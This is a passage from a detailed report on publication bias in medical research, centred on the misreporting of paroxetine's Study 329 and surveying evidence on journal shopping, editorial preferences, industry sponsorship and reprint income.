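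According to Nardo, the *American Journal of Psychiatry* was still the target in late April 2000. In a puzzling document from June, the cover page discusses changes to make before submitting to that journal, but the next page is a letter from the agency to Keller, enclosing copies of the manuscript and a draft cover letter for the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* (*JAACAP*). Jureidini and colleagues call the April version the first draft for *JAACAP*, so the change may have happened earlier than Nardo thought.

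No known document explains the choice of *JAACAP*. Nardo suspected "some kind of political dealings", partly because the journal's editor, Mina Dulcan, had added Keller's first name to the greeting of a letter, but admitted having nothing to back this up. A friendly greeting between two academic psychiatrists proves very little. The choice may have been innocent, since the trial was about depressed adolescents and the doctors who treat them read *JAACAP*. A company that wanted more prescriptions for adolescents would also have wanted to reach those doctors. Either motive, or both, could explain the choice.

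One *JAMA* reviewer complained that the paper's definitions of "remission" (a score of 8 or below) and "response" overlapped. In the next version, the authors removed remission from the outcomes listed in the methods section but still reported its favourable result where a reader would expect the result for response. This hid the overlap and made the paper more misleading.

Reviewers at *JAACAP* also raised problems. One commented that the results did not clearly show that paroxetine worked. A reviewer asked which outcomes were primary, and the authors had to name them. Reviewers also asked why the authors hadn't adjusted the statistics for the number of outcomes. After two rounds of replies, the journal accepted the paper in early 2001 and published it that July. The article now named both primary outcomes, but its results section wrongly claimed a significant benefit on "response", while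 its table gave the correct, nonsignificant figure of P = 0.11. It concluded that paroxetine "is generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents", much as Laden's first draft had.

The account of side effects also changed between drafts. The company's report recorded serious adverse events in 11 of the 93 patients on paroxetine and 2 of the 87 on placebo. Early drafts did not discuss these events. McCafferty added a paragraph describing them and noting that doctors considered several possibly related to the drug. Someone altered that paragraph before publication, so the article attributed only one patient's headache to paroxetine. McHenry and Jureidini think the change came from within the company but could not establish who made it.

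The second submission was arguably journal shopping by the test used earlier in the report. Reviewers had identified serious weaknesses, and the authors and company then submitted the same conclusion to another journal with the weaknesses better hidden. *JAACAP*'s reviewers found the problem, but its editor published the paper anyway. This differs from the usual picture of journal shopping, in which a sponsor finds reviewers who miss the problem. In a 2007 BBC programme Dulcan expressed no regrets and said the paper had prompted useful discussion.

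The files prove that the company had a commercial motive for the way it released the results. They don't show whether it picked *JAACAP* because it expected the paper to be accepted more easily there, or how much the academics knew. Ten or more of the 22 named authors made no recognisable contribution to the text, according to McHenry and Jureidini, while Keller and a few others made many small changes. The authors deny that the paper was ghostwritten.

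### What the article was worth

In March 2001, before publication, a public relations firm working for the company looked at the results and dropped its plans for wide media coverage. One of its staff wrote that the study "did not really show Paxil was effective in treating adolescent depression". That August, the company's sales representatives received reprints with a memo stating that the trial had demonstrated "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

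The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents, and in 2002 one of its reviewers judged Study 329 a failed trial. That year, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) takes this figure from the New York attorney general, who had sued the company. Some doctors would have prescribed the drug without the article on Study 329, so the figure doesn't measure the article's effect.

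Other researchers relied on the article. McHenry and Jureidini found 153 later papers that commented on how well paroxetine had worked in Study 329. They judged that 68 of these repeated false claims, 54 were likely to leave readers with too favourable an impression, and only 31 reported the result accurately. Publication in *JAMA* would have brought the trial more readers, but the less prominent journal was enough to get it into the medical literature as a success.

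### The reanalysis and the authors' reply

Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*, which the *BMJ* published as part of a project to correct misreported trials from their original data. They used the outcomes in the protocol and obtained access to patient data from GlaxoSmithKline. Average Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.20). They also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and more serious adverse events of other kinds, in the paroxetine group.

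Ten of the original authors objected in a letter to the *BMJ* (Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, 2016). They wrote that the academics, not the company, had added the extra outcomes, and that this happened before unblinding. They argued that specialists had by then come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young patients. They also pointed out that the 2001 article had printed the P values for both primary outcomes, and they defended its conclusion as justified by what was known at the time. They cited an FDA analysis in which the trial taken alone showed no significant increase in suicidality. Finally, they accused the reanalysts of bias because Jon Jureidini had worked for lawyers suing the company. The reanalysis had disclosed this, and also that David Healy, another member of the team, was an expert witness for plaintiffs in paroxetine cases.

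Some of this is right. Documents from before the unblinding do mention some of the added outcomes. Both sides agree that coding side effects from old records involves judgement, and the reanalysts examined the detailed records of only 93 patients, who had either dropped out or become suicidal. But the defence of the outcomes is hard to accept in full. No known document from before the unblinding mentions the depressed mood item of the second scale, and the first to mention it came at least eight months after the unblinding. Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016), in *Study 329*, add that neither the company nor the authors have produced the analysis plan that supposedly listed the new measures. Two of the four favourable outcomes also came from the Hamilton scale, which is odd if that scale was the problem.

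The argument about suicidality is even weaker. According to Keller's letter, the FDA's range for the relative risk in this trial was 0.42 to 33.21. That range is compatible with both a slight protective effect and a thirtyfold increase in risk, so it offers no reassurance. When the FDA combined the trials of similar antidepressants in young people, patients on the drugs had about twice the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

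### Still in print

In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a wide range of US civil and criminal charges, including that it had promoted paroxetine for adolescents and helped publish a misleading article about it. The article remained in *JAACAP* without a warning. Critics had asked Brown University to support a retraction, but its dean of medicine refused, according to The Brown Daily Herald (2013).

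The journal issued its first formal warning on 30 September 2025 by attaching an expression of concern, a notice telling readers that it is looking into questions about an article. Three weeks earlier, George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of young people who killed themselves after taking the drug, had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* quotes Murgatroyd and Jureidini, who both believe the lawsuit prompted the notice. The journal would not comment on the timing. The notice refers to "concerns that have been raised" without naming them.

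A judge dismissed Murgatroyd's lawsuit on 24 March 2026. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) explains that Murgatroyd had sued under a consumer protection law but failed to show that a journal article counted as a consumer good. The judge did not consider whether the article was misleading, and Murgatroyd was left free to try again.

In July 2026 the journal had still not retracted the article, and Healy (2026) complained in *You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable* that the notice was very hard to find on Elsevier's site. Healy also quoted GlaxoSmithKline's French website, which still described the trial as supporting a benefit in adolescents, "mainly from the secondary measures". Murgatroyd has since sued Elsevier again, as Demasi describes in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*. The new case asks the court to make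 Elsevier show customers a corrective notice before they pay for the article, but does not ask for a retraction.

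## Do unfavourable trials end up in less prominent journals?

Unfavourable cancer trials do end up in less prominent journals on average, but the measurements for medicine as a whole conflict. Researchers look beyond single cases such as Study 329 by sorting a large set of trials by result and comparing the impact factors of the journals that published them. As in the FDA's reviews, trials are positive if they succeeded on their main outcome and negative if they failed.

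### Barcelona and the cancer trials

The main evidence against a gap comes from *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication* (Suñé, Suñé and Montoro, 2013), which followed every drug trial that the ethics committee of a large Barcelona hospital approved between 1997 and 2004. By early 2010, 785 of these trials had ended, and companies had sponsored 89% of them. Because the researchers started from approvals, their list included unpublished trials. They could also read the final reports that sponsors had sent to the committee, which were the only source of results they found for 65 trials.

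The researchers classed 212 trials as positive and 186 as negative. Most of the rest had no comparison group or no results that the researchers could find. Journals published 85% of the positive trials and 69% of the negative ones. The median time from the end of the trial to publication was 2.1 years for positive trials and 3.2 years for negative ones. But the published negative trials appeared in journals at least as prominent. Their median impact factor was higher, although chance could explain the difference (P = 0.17). Among phase 3 and 4 trials, the later and usually larger ones, impact factors were also higher for negative trials, and the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.03).

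Abi Jaoude, Kouzy and colleagues (2021), in *Impact factor and citation metrics in phase III cancer trials*, examined 790 papers reporting the primary outcomes of randomised phase III cancer trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Negative papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors. At least three-quarters of the positive papers were in journals with an impact factor of 26.3 or more, while at least three-quarters of the negative ones were in journals at or below that figure.

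In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers*, Wells, Fundytus and colleagues (2022) also found a gap among 352 phase III trials published between 2014 and 2017. The two cancer studies probably include many of the same trials, so they don't independently confirm each other.

| Study | Trials | Median impact factor, positive | Median impact factor, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
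| Suñé and colleagues, all phases | 308 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| The same, phases 3 and 4 only | 271 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Abi Jaoude and colleagues | 768 | 35.4 | 26.3 |
| Wells and colleagues, three cancers | 348 | 24 | 14 |
| The same, gastrointestinal only | 126 | 14 | 13 |

The newest study covers only leading journals. In *Balancing the Positives and Negatives*, Vipler, Arnet and colleagues (2026) classified 3,600 randomised trials that five leading general journals published between 2014 and 2023. They found that 31% were negative, a share that stayed steady over the decade but varied widely between journals, from 22% in *The Lancet* to 51% in the *BMJ* and *JAMA*. We can't tell whether 31% is too low without knowing what share of all finished trials was negative, but the results show that negative trials can get into very prominent journals.

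### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that impact factors differ between fields. Negative trials of breast cancer appeared in journals with a median impact factor of 16, while positive trials of gastrointestinal cancers typically appeared in journals with lower impact factors. The Barcelona trials came from 41 specialties, and Suñé's team did not adjust the impact factors for specialty. If more of the negative trials came from fields with highly cited journals, they would look prominent for reasons unrelated to their results.

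Comparing trials that asked the same question avoids this problem. *Journal impact factor, trial effect size, and methodological quality appear scantly related* (Saginur, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) compared 189 trials from 29 systematic reviews, each covering a particular treatment. Across all topics, trials with a significant difference in deaths tended to be in journals with higher impact factors, but within topics the link was no longer significant. Trials in which the treatment cut deaths by more than half had 1.4 times the odds of appearing in a journal with an impact factor above 5, compared with trials showing a smaller benefit. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 4.4, so a strong link in either direction remains possible. Deaths were the primary outcome in only 10% of these trials, and editors would mostly have judged the others by different results.

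Saginur's team found that larger trials were more likely to be in high-impact journals, at least before adjusting for other features. Larger trials also reach significance more easily, so size may explain some of the gap in impact factor between positive and negative cancer trials. Abi Jaoude's team did not adjust for size, but they did adjust for funding, type of cancer, type of treatment and whether the trial led to an FDA approval. After those adjustments, a positive result was still associated with an impact factor 7.8 points higher, and FDA approval with a further 22.4 points. Editors have good reason to want trials that will change how doctors treat patients, and such trials are more often positive.

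In Barcelona, 58 of the 186 negative trials and 32 of the 212 positive ones never reached a journal, so they have no impact factor to compare. If sponsors and investigators mostly left small, dull negative trials unpublished, the comparison would include mainly the important ones, which would raise the negative median. With the unpublished trials included, the published quartiles imply that at least 21% of all the positive trials reached a journal with an impact factor of 28.4 or more, against at most 17% of the negative ones. That difference is small and may well be due to chance, but it no longer favours the negative trials.

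Outcome switching also makes the comparison less clear. When the article was the only source of a trial's results, Suñé and colleagues classed the trial by the main outcome the article named, even if the protocol had named another. They acknowledge that some of the trials they classed as positive may really have been negative.

Finally, impact factor is a poor measure of how many doctors see a paper, because it is based on citations, which come from researchers. A widely read journal for family doctors could have a modest impact factor and still be the best place to promote a drug. The gabapentin comparison used circulation instead, which is closer to what a sales department cares about. Impact factors also change from year to year, but both the Barcelona study and the larger cancer study applied a single list to papers from many years.

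I'm convinced there is a gap in lung and breast cancer, but the evidence doesn't establish a similar one for medicine in general. None of these studies shows who caused the pattern. Suñé's team inferred from their results that the bias arises mainly when people decide whether to submit a paper. That may be right, but the impact factors of published papers can't confirm it, because they leave out every rejection.

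### Less visible than a small journal

A trial result can be public and still reach few readers, for example if it appears only as a conference abstract, a short summary that doctors rarely see after the meeting. *Barriers towards the publication of academic drug trials*, a Danish follow-up, found that 16 of 30 unpublished academic trials had come out in some other form, such as a conference presentation. *Impact of study outcome on submission and acceptance metrics* (Evoniuk, Mansi and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 1,064 GlaxoSmithKline drug studies and found 77 that had appeared only as abstracts. Most of these were phase I studies, the earliest tests in people. Studies with good and bad results were about equally likely to appear only as abstracts, so the company doesn't seem to have used abstracts mainly to hide failures.

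Some trials are also published only in pooled papers, which combine several trials. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* traced 164 trials from companies' applications to the FDA. Of these, 100 had their own article, 26 appeared only in pooled papers, and another 15 were published incompletely, in a pooled paper or an abstract. Pooling can be sensible for small studies that no journal would take alone, but it can also place a failed trial among successful ones, as the gabapentin review did.

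Studies that compare journals by impact factor would miss the difference between a journal and its supplements, which are separate issues that a sponsor often pays for. A paper in a supplement carries the main journal's name, so a researcher would normally give it the main journal's impact factor, even if fewer people read it or the editors checked it less carefully.

A trial can be even harder to find if it is published in a language other than English, or in a journal that the main databases don't index, than if it is in a less prominent journal. In *Assessment of Language and Indexing Biases Among Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2020) traced 891 registered drug trials with sponsors in mainland China, 470 of which had been published in a journal. Among the published trials, 85% of the positive ones were in English, compared with 62% of the negative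 ones. A search of the three main English-language databases would have missed 12% of the published positive trials and 26% of the negative ones. Four-fifths of these trials had no company funding, so sales can't usually be the explanation. Jia's team points instead to the career value of publishing in English.

Chinese-language journals have not always published many failed trials, though. *Bibliometric and content analysis of the Cochrane Complementary Medicine Field specialized register* cites a 1998 review in which 99% of Chinese trials of treatments other than acupuncture reported positive results. Researchers presumably either left failed trials from that period unpublished in any language or presented them as successes.

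Some trial results appear only in a public register. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* found no journal article for half of 594 trials with results posted there. Stein (2008), in *Archives of Drug Information*, launched a free online journal for drug studies that traditional journals would not usually take, including negative ones. This gets the results published, but a journal is unlikely to be prominent if it is known for taking papers that others don't want.

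In *Patterns of Scientific and Clinical Impact in Cancer Randomized Clinical Trials*, Nghiem, Vaidya and Unger (2022) examined 164 trials from an American cancer research network. Positive trials received an average of 66 citations a year, compared with 23.5 for negative ones. In Abi Jaoude's larger sample, a positive result made no clear difference to citations after adjustment for the journal, FDA approval and other features. The journal a positive trial appears in and what the trial leads to, such as FDA approval, may therefore explain most of its extra citations.

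### The arithmetic of repeated submission

An author who tries several journals may get a seriously flawed paper published even if each journal rejects most such papers. Suppose each journal independently has a 20% chance of accepting the paper. The chance that at least one accepts it is 36% with two journals, about 67% with five (1 − 0.8⁵), and 89% with ten.

The 20% is only an illustration. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias* reports a similar overall acceptance rate, 21%, for drug-trial manuscripts at eight journals, but that figure includes both sound and flawed papers, and individual journals' rates ranged from 11% to 59%.

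The calculation also assumes that a rejection by one journal has no bearing on what happens at the next, but the same paper goes to each journal, and in a small specialty two journals may even ask the same reviewer. Suppose half of all flawed papers have an obvious flaw and a 2% chance of acceptance at each journal, while the other half have a subtle flaw and a 38% chance. The average is still 20%, but after five tries 10% of the first group and 91% of the second will have got through, or about 50% overall instead of 67%.

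The figure is higher if authors move to a less selective journal after each rejection. If the chance of acceptance starts at 20% and rises by five percentage points each time, the chance of being accepted within five tries is 84%. Authors can also improve their chances by using the reviews to correct the flaw or, as with Study 329, to hide it better.

Most authors get a paper accepted in fewer than five tries or stop trying. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* surveyed authors outside clinical medicine and found that 65% of 10,580 manuscripts were published in the first journal tried, while only 3.4% had been rejected by four or more. Each rejection delayed publication by 234 days on average, and a company with a launch date may not want to wait that long.

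### Submission histories

To measure journal shopping directly, researchers would need each trial's submission history: the journals it was sent to, in order, the version each one received, the reviewers' comments and what the authors changed afterwards. These records are normally confidential, but two companies have published summaries of theirs.

*Cross-sectional study of Pfizer-sponsored clinical trials* (Mooney and Fay, 2016) covered 66 papers from Pfizer trials that ended in 2010. Of these, 31 were accepted by the first journal they were submitted to, 19 by the second, 13 by the third and one by the fourth, with no information on the other two. The median time from the end of the trial to publication was 28 months for papers accepted by the first journal and 40 months for those accepted by the third. Editors had turned down half of the rejected manuscripts without sending them to reviewers.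 Sending those manuscripts to another journal was ordinary resubmission, because there was no detailed criticism to evade.

The GlaxoSmithKline review separated positive results from negative ones, which Mooney and Fay did not. Journals accepted 56% of the positive studies and 48% of the negative ones at the first attempt, a difference that could be chance (P = 0.17). The company had to submit 10% of all studies, and 13% of the negative ones, three or more times. This is some evidence that negative trials are slightly harder to publish, but no evidence that the company made unusual efforts to place favourable ones. However, employees of the companies studied wrote both papers, and neither paper compared the versions sent to successive journals, so we can't tell from the submission counts whether a company addressed criticism or ignored it.

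Journals can also study this question by tracing the papers they reject. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* found that 243 of 331 articles rejected by the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* (73%) later appeared elsewhere, in 84 different journals. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* cites a similar figure, 72%, for a radiation oncology journal, whose rejected papers mostly moved to journals with lower impact factors. Both samples included other kinds of article as well as trials.

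In *Feasibility study to examine discrepancy rates in prespecified and reported outcomes*, Weston, Dwan and colleagues (2016) followed a random sample of 21 trials that the *BMJ* had rejected and whose authors had supplied a protocol. Within about a year and a half, 12 had appeared in other journals. Editors had rejected 16 of the 21 without outside review, and many of the reasons for rejection concerned priority or fit. Five rejections were for a more serious fault. The researchers had registered the trial only after it began, which makes it harder to know whether they had chosen the outcomes in advance.

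None of the 21 trials had purely commercial funding, so we can learn little about drug companies from this sample. But researchers could use the same method on company trials. Weston's team had the rejected manuscripts and knew which had been published elsewhere, so they could have checked whether the authors had fixed the problems before submitting them elsewhere, but they compared manuscripts with final articles only for the trials that the *BMJ* accepted.

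## Do journals favour company trials?

Medical journals accept company trials much more often than other trials, but most of the difference seems to come from company trials being larger and better organised. The difference doesn't show whether editors prefer positive results, because a journal could accept more company trials and still be equally likely to accept those with positive and negative results.

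### Positive and negative results

For *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, Marlies van Lent and colleagues obtained submission records from the *BMJ* and seven specialty journals and found 472 reports of randomised drug trials among almost 16,000 manuscripts. The journals published 60 of the 287 positive trials (20.9%) and 38 of the 185 negative ones (20.5%). After adjustment for size, sponsor and other features, positive and negative trials had the same odds of acceptance (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.66). The interval is wide enough that a moderate preference in either direction remains possible.

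*Annals of the Rheumatic Diseases* had a large effect on these totals. It accepted 25 of the 37 positive trials and 8 of the 19 negative trials submitted to it. The other seven journals accepted 14% of positive trials and 18% of negative ones.

The sample may also make journals look fairer than they are. Van Lent's team asked six major general journals for access, and only the *BMJ* agreed. Editors who already tried to judge papers regardless of their results had less reason to refuse.

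*Publication bias in editorial decision making* (Olson, Rennie and colleagues, 2002) followed 745 reports of controlled trials submitted to *JAMA* between 1996 and 1999. The journal published 20.4% of the positive trials and 15.0% of the negative ones. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.30, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. That interval includes nearly double the odds for positive trials, so the study does not rule out a preference at *JAMA*, although people often cite it as showing there was none. *Predictors of publication* (Lee, Boyd and colleagues, 2006) found no advantage for significant results among 1,107 manuscripts of all kinds at the *BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Only 68 were accepted, so that estimate is even less precise.

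A deeper problem is that comparing acceptance rates can miss editors' bias, as the statistician Stephen Senn explains in *Misunderstanding publication bias* (2012). Suppose editors prefer positive results and authors know it. Authors will then submit a negative trial only if it is good enough to have a reasonable chance of acceptance. In Senn's invented example, authors want at least a 20% chance. A positive trial reaches that with a quality score of 46 out of 100, while a negative one needs 66. Papers at the two thresholds have the same chance of acceptance, even though the journal is biased.

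Senn cites a study of an orthopaedic journal that fits this account. The negative manuscripts submitted there were of higher quality than the positive ones, but the journal was no more likely to accept them. Van Lent's team found no difference in size or number of centres between the positive and negative trials in their sample. This is slight evidence against Senn's explanation for that sample, but the team did not score the trials' quality. Olson's team did adjust for indicators of quality, and their estimate still leaned towards positive results. A modest editorial preference for them therefore remains plausible.

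Experiments avoid Senn's problem because reviewers judge versions of the same trial with different results. In the experiment with an invented manuscript described earlier, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals returned reviews. They recommended the positive version more often and found about half as many of the deliberate errors in it (0.41 per reviewer, against 0.85 in the other version). They also scored its methods section higher, although that section was identical in both versions. Van Lent's team cite an older experiment that found no preference for positive results.

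Editors in van Lent's sample rejected 47% of the drug trials without outside review, so reviewers' preferences could not have affected those decisions. To test editors as well, van Lent's team suggested randomly assigning real manuscripts either to ordinary review or to a first round with the results removed. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a pilot of results-free review at *BMC Psychology*, in which editors and reviewers would first judge a study on its rationale and methods alone.

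### Papers that editors never see

Studies seem to stay unpublished mainly because nobody submits them, and editors can't reject papers they never receive. The earlier figure of six rejections among 124 unpublished studies comes from *Factors influencing publication of research results* (1992). Dickersin, Min and Meinert followed 737 studies that two ethics boards at Johns Hopkins had approved in or before 1980. Studies with significant results had about 2.5 times higher odds of publication than studies without them. The studies were not only drug trials, and the rejection count relies on the investigators' own accounts.

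Surveys of authors give similar results. McGauran and colleagues report that the most common reasons for not submitting a paper were negative results and a lack of interest, time or other resources. Some of those authors may have expected rejection. If so, editors' preferences, or just their reputation for having them, could keep negative trials from being published without appearing in rejection statistics.

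From 2009, GlaxoSmithKline required its staff to submit nearly all human drug studies to a journal within 18 months. Evoniuk and colleagues found that the company submitted 92% of its negative studies and 79% of its positive ones. Many of the unsubmitted positive studies merely confirmed that two formulations of a drug behaved alike in the body. These figures come from one company that had promised to publish, so they show that a sponsor can submit most of its negative studies, but not that sponsors usually do.

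### Why company trials do better

Van Lent's team called a trial "industry-sponsored" if a company was its named sponsor, or if the company had funded it and taken part in the design, analysis, writing or decision to publish. Journals accepted 44 of these 110 trials (40.0%), compared with 27 of the 213 trials with no company involvement (12.7%). Journals accepted 18.1% of trials with lesser company support, such as free drugs.

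Company trials often have features that would attract an editor regardless of who funded them. Each feature below was associated with a higher acceptance rate in the sample.

| Feature | Accepted with it | Accepted without it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 patients | 28% | 15% |
| More than one centre | 31% | 11% |
| Entry in a trial register | 23% | 11% |
| Corresponding author in Europe or the United States | 26% | 12% |

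Before adjustment, company trials had a 40% chance of acceptance (odds of 44 to 66) and trials without company involvement had a 12.7% chance (27 to 186), an odds ratio of 4.59. Adjusting for these features, the trial's result, and the journal's type and impact factor reduced the ratio to 1.79 (confidence interval 0.90 to 3.58). At that ratio, a company trial would have about a 21% chance of acceptance if a comparable trial without company involvement had a 12.7% chance. Differences other than company involvement therefore account for most of the gap, and chance could account for the rest because the confidence interval includes 1.

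However, company trials kept a significant advantage when van Lent's team compared accepted papers only with those that editors had rejected outright (odds ratio 2.35, interval 1.06 to 5.23). Editors make those decisions alone, so a preference for company papers might well show up there. But this was one of three overlapping comparisons, and the lower end of its interval is close to 1. The researchers also had no measure of how new or clinically important a trial was, or how well written its report was, and companies often pay for professional writers.

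Differences between journals may explain part of the remaining gap. *Annals of the Rheumatic Diseases* accepted 59% of the drug trials it received, while no other journal in the sample accepted more than 30%. If companies sent it an unusually large share of their trials, their acceptance rate across the whole sample would look high. Adjusting for impact factor would not fully correct this, because journals with similar impact factors accepted a far smaller share.

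Other evidence is mixed. Van Lent's team note that Olson's *JAMA* study found no difference by source of funding, while the orthopaedic study found that commercially funded research did better. *Should journals sell reprints?* (Jefferson, 2011) describes a review of 259 influenza vaccine studies in which company-funded research appeared in more prominent journals, although its size and quality were similar. Jefferson suspected that the journals contributed to this difference. But the review covered only published studies, so companies may simply have submitted to more prominent journals.

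### What journals gain

Company trials earn journals money and raise their impact factors by attracting citations. Lundh, Barbateskovic and colleagues (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest at Medical Journals*, examined 1,353 randomised trials in six leading general journals. Among trials published in 2005 and 2006, those with company support received at least one and a half times as many citations as those without it, and more than twice as many in three of the journals. The researchers also recalculated each journal's impact factor without the trials that companies had wholly or partly supported, and asked the journals about their income.

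| Journal | Fall in impact factor without company-supported trials | Income from advertising | Income from reprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 15% | 23% (owner) | Not disclosed |
| *The Lancet* | 6% | 1% | 41% |
| *JAMA* | 5% | 53% (owner) | 12% (owner) |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 4% | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| *Archives of Internal Medicine* | 4% | 53% (owner) | 12% (owner) |
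| *BMJ* | 1% | 16% | 3% |

Only the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* supplied figures. For the American journals, Lundh's team used tax returns that cover everything the journals' owners publish, so the share of *JAMA*'s own income that came from reprints could be higher or lower than 12%.

*Annals of Internal Medicine* lost an estimated $1 million to $1.5 million in advertising after it published a study criticising drug advertisements. But Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* until 2004, considers advertising the least corrupting kind of dependence on drug companies because readers can see it and discount it. In *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies*, he argues that a favourable trial is worth thousands of pages of advertising to a company because it carries the journal's approval.

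Journals earn money from that approval by selling reprints. *An Unbiased Scientific Record Should Be Everyone's Agenda*, an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, cites a newspaper report that the *New England Journal of Medicine* sold 929,400 reprints of one rofecoxib trial, mostly to the drug's maker, Merck, for more than $697,000. Jefferson compared eight journals' reprint prices with an office supply shop's printing prices and found that the journals charged about 13 times as much per page.

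*High reprint orders in medical journals and pharmaceutical industry funding* (Handel, Patel and colleagues) examined the largest reprint orders at seven journals between 2002 and 2009. Among these orders, the median at *The Lancet* was 126,350 copies, costing about £287,000, and the largest cost £1.55 million. The median cost at the *BMJ* was about £12,500. Across the seven journals, articles with large orders had 8.6 times the odds of being entirely company-funded as other articles in the same sections.

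Companies buy reprints of their own trials, but Handel and colleagues say there is no evidence that editors choose papers with sales in mind, and point out that the orders come only after publication. But editors may expect an order before they accept a paper. Lundh and colleagues cite Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, who has described companies offering to buy large numbers of reprints and sometimes threatening to withdraw a paper if the reviews were too critical. A company that carried out this threat could then shop for a more lenient journal, using the money from reprints as leverage.

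If reprint sales influenced editors, journals should accept positive company trials more often than negative ones, because companies have little reason to buy reprints of negative trials. In van Lent's sample, journals accepted 41% of positive company trials and 37.5% of negative ones, a small difference based on only 32 negative trials. But the sample was poorly suited to detecting the effect, because six of the eight journals belonged to the *BMJ*'s publisher, and because *The Lancet*, which had far more reprint income, was not included.

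UT Austin's *Commercial Payments Linked to Biased Articles in Medical Journals*, a university press release, describes a larger study of 159 journals. Articles in journals that accepted reprint fees were nearly three times as likely to have authors who received industry payments. The headline overstates this finding, because payments to authors don't measure bias in their articles. Journals about drug treatment probably sell more reprints and have more authors who consult for drug companies.

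### Supplements and paid-for journals

A sponsor can avoid much of the competition for journal space by paying for a supplement, which often collects papers from a company-funded meeting. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes a 2003 supplement to *Psychopharmacology Bulletin* on ten years' experience with paroxetine, which GlaxoSmithKline supported with an "unrestricted educational grant". In it, well-known psychiatrists discussed using the drug for many conditions, including mood and anxiety disorders in children and adolescents. The supplement disclosed the grant, but not what part the company or its writing agency, Scientific Therapeutics Information, had played in producing and approving the papers. The same agency had also worked on Study 329.

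The *BMJ* and *The Lancet* earned nothing from supplements in 2005 and 2006, and some specialty journals carry little company-funded research. In *Little Fish Are Less Likely to Take the Bait* (2005), Harvey Marcovitch, an editor at the *BMJ*'s publisher, found that manufacturers had funded only seven of the 198 papers in 12 issues of *Archives of Disease in Childhood*. The journal had also published a sponsored supplement about one drug, which angered some subscribers even though it was clearly labelled.

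Between 2000 and 2005, Elsevier's Australian office published several titles that looked like medical journals but that drug companies had paid for. Merck paid for the best known, the *Australasian Journal of Bone and Joint Medicine*, which consisted largely of reprinted or summarised articles, many favourable to Merck's drugs. The journal did not disclose Merck's role, which became widely known in 2009 through an Australian lawsuit over rofecoxib. Elsevier then admitted that the titles had lacked proper disclosure. Because they mostly recycled existing articles, they had little effect on where new trials appeared, but they made marketing material look like an independent journal.

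### Editors' replies and disclosure

Editors generally answer that they choose papers on merit and leave the finances to others. In a debate summarised by The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), Jane Smith, then deputy editor of the *BMJ*, accepted that editorial selection is never free of bias, but saw no reason to single out reprint income among the many possible influences. Smith also argued that if journals stopped selling reprints, companies would find other ways to get favourable articles to doctors. Dave Jago, who was responsible for the finances of a group of journals, commented that he never discussed the sales potential of particular papers with editors. He argued that reprints were valuable only because of the journal's authority, so editors served the business best by picking the best papers.

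That is a good argument against publishing obviously weak trials for money, but it is less reassuring when the choice is between two sound papers, only one of which will sell. Editors also don't always stay out of commercial matters. At the 2007 planners' meeting described by Sismondo and Nicholson, one journal editor openly asked the audience for manuscripts, and another spoke of "the acclaim and the revenue" that follow publication in a big journal. In *Editors, Publishers, Impact Factors, and Reprint Income* (2010), Marcovitch recalls hearing editors support a paper because it was likely to attract citations.

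Several critics would settle for disclosure. Jefferson proposed that journals fill in a form like the one authors complete, listing what each company had spent on reprints. *PLoS Medicine*, which doesn't depend on reprint sales, published its own sources of income for 2009 in *Increased Responsibility and Transparency in an Era of Increased Visibility* (2010). When Handel's team asked for reprint figures, *JAMA* called them proprietary, the *New England Journal of Medicine* cited its business practice, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* said compiling them would take too much work.

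Richard Smith has suggested that journals also use copyright to protect this income. In *The hypocrisy of medical journals over transparency* (2018), he writes that journals deny drug companies the CC-BY licence, which lets anyone copy an article, because the companies could then print their own reprints. Smith backed a proposal that companies make the licence a condition of publishing, as many public funders already do. Companies could then hand out any number of copies without paying the journal.

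The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks editors to publish regular statements of their own and their staff's conflicts of interest. It also asks journals to name the funders of their supplements. Its recommendations do not require a journal to disclose how much it earns from reprints or which companies bought them.

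## How many trials go unpublished, and how far does that inflate a drug's apparent benefit?

Nearly a third of the trials of 12 older antidepressants never had a journal article of their own, and the articles that did appear made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. The distortion is smaller for newer antidepressants and for schizophrenia drugs. It was large enough to make the antidepressant reboxetine look useful when it was apparently ineffective.

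### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in print

In 2008 Turner and colleagues matched the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with journal articles. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials of short-term treatment for depression, with 12,564 patients. If Turner's team found no article for a trial, they asked the company whether one existed, eventually by certified letter.

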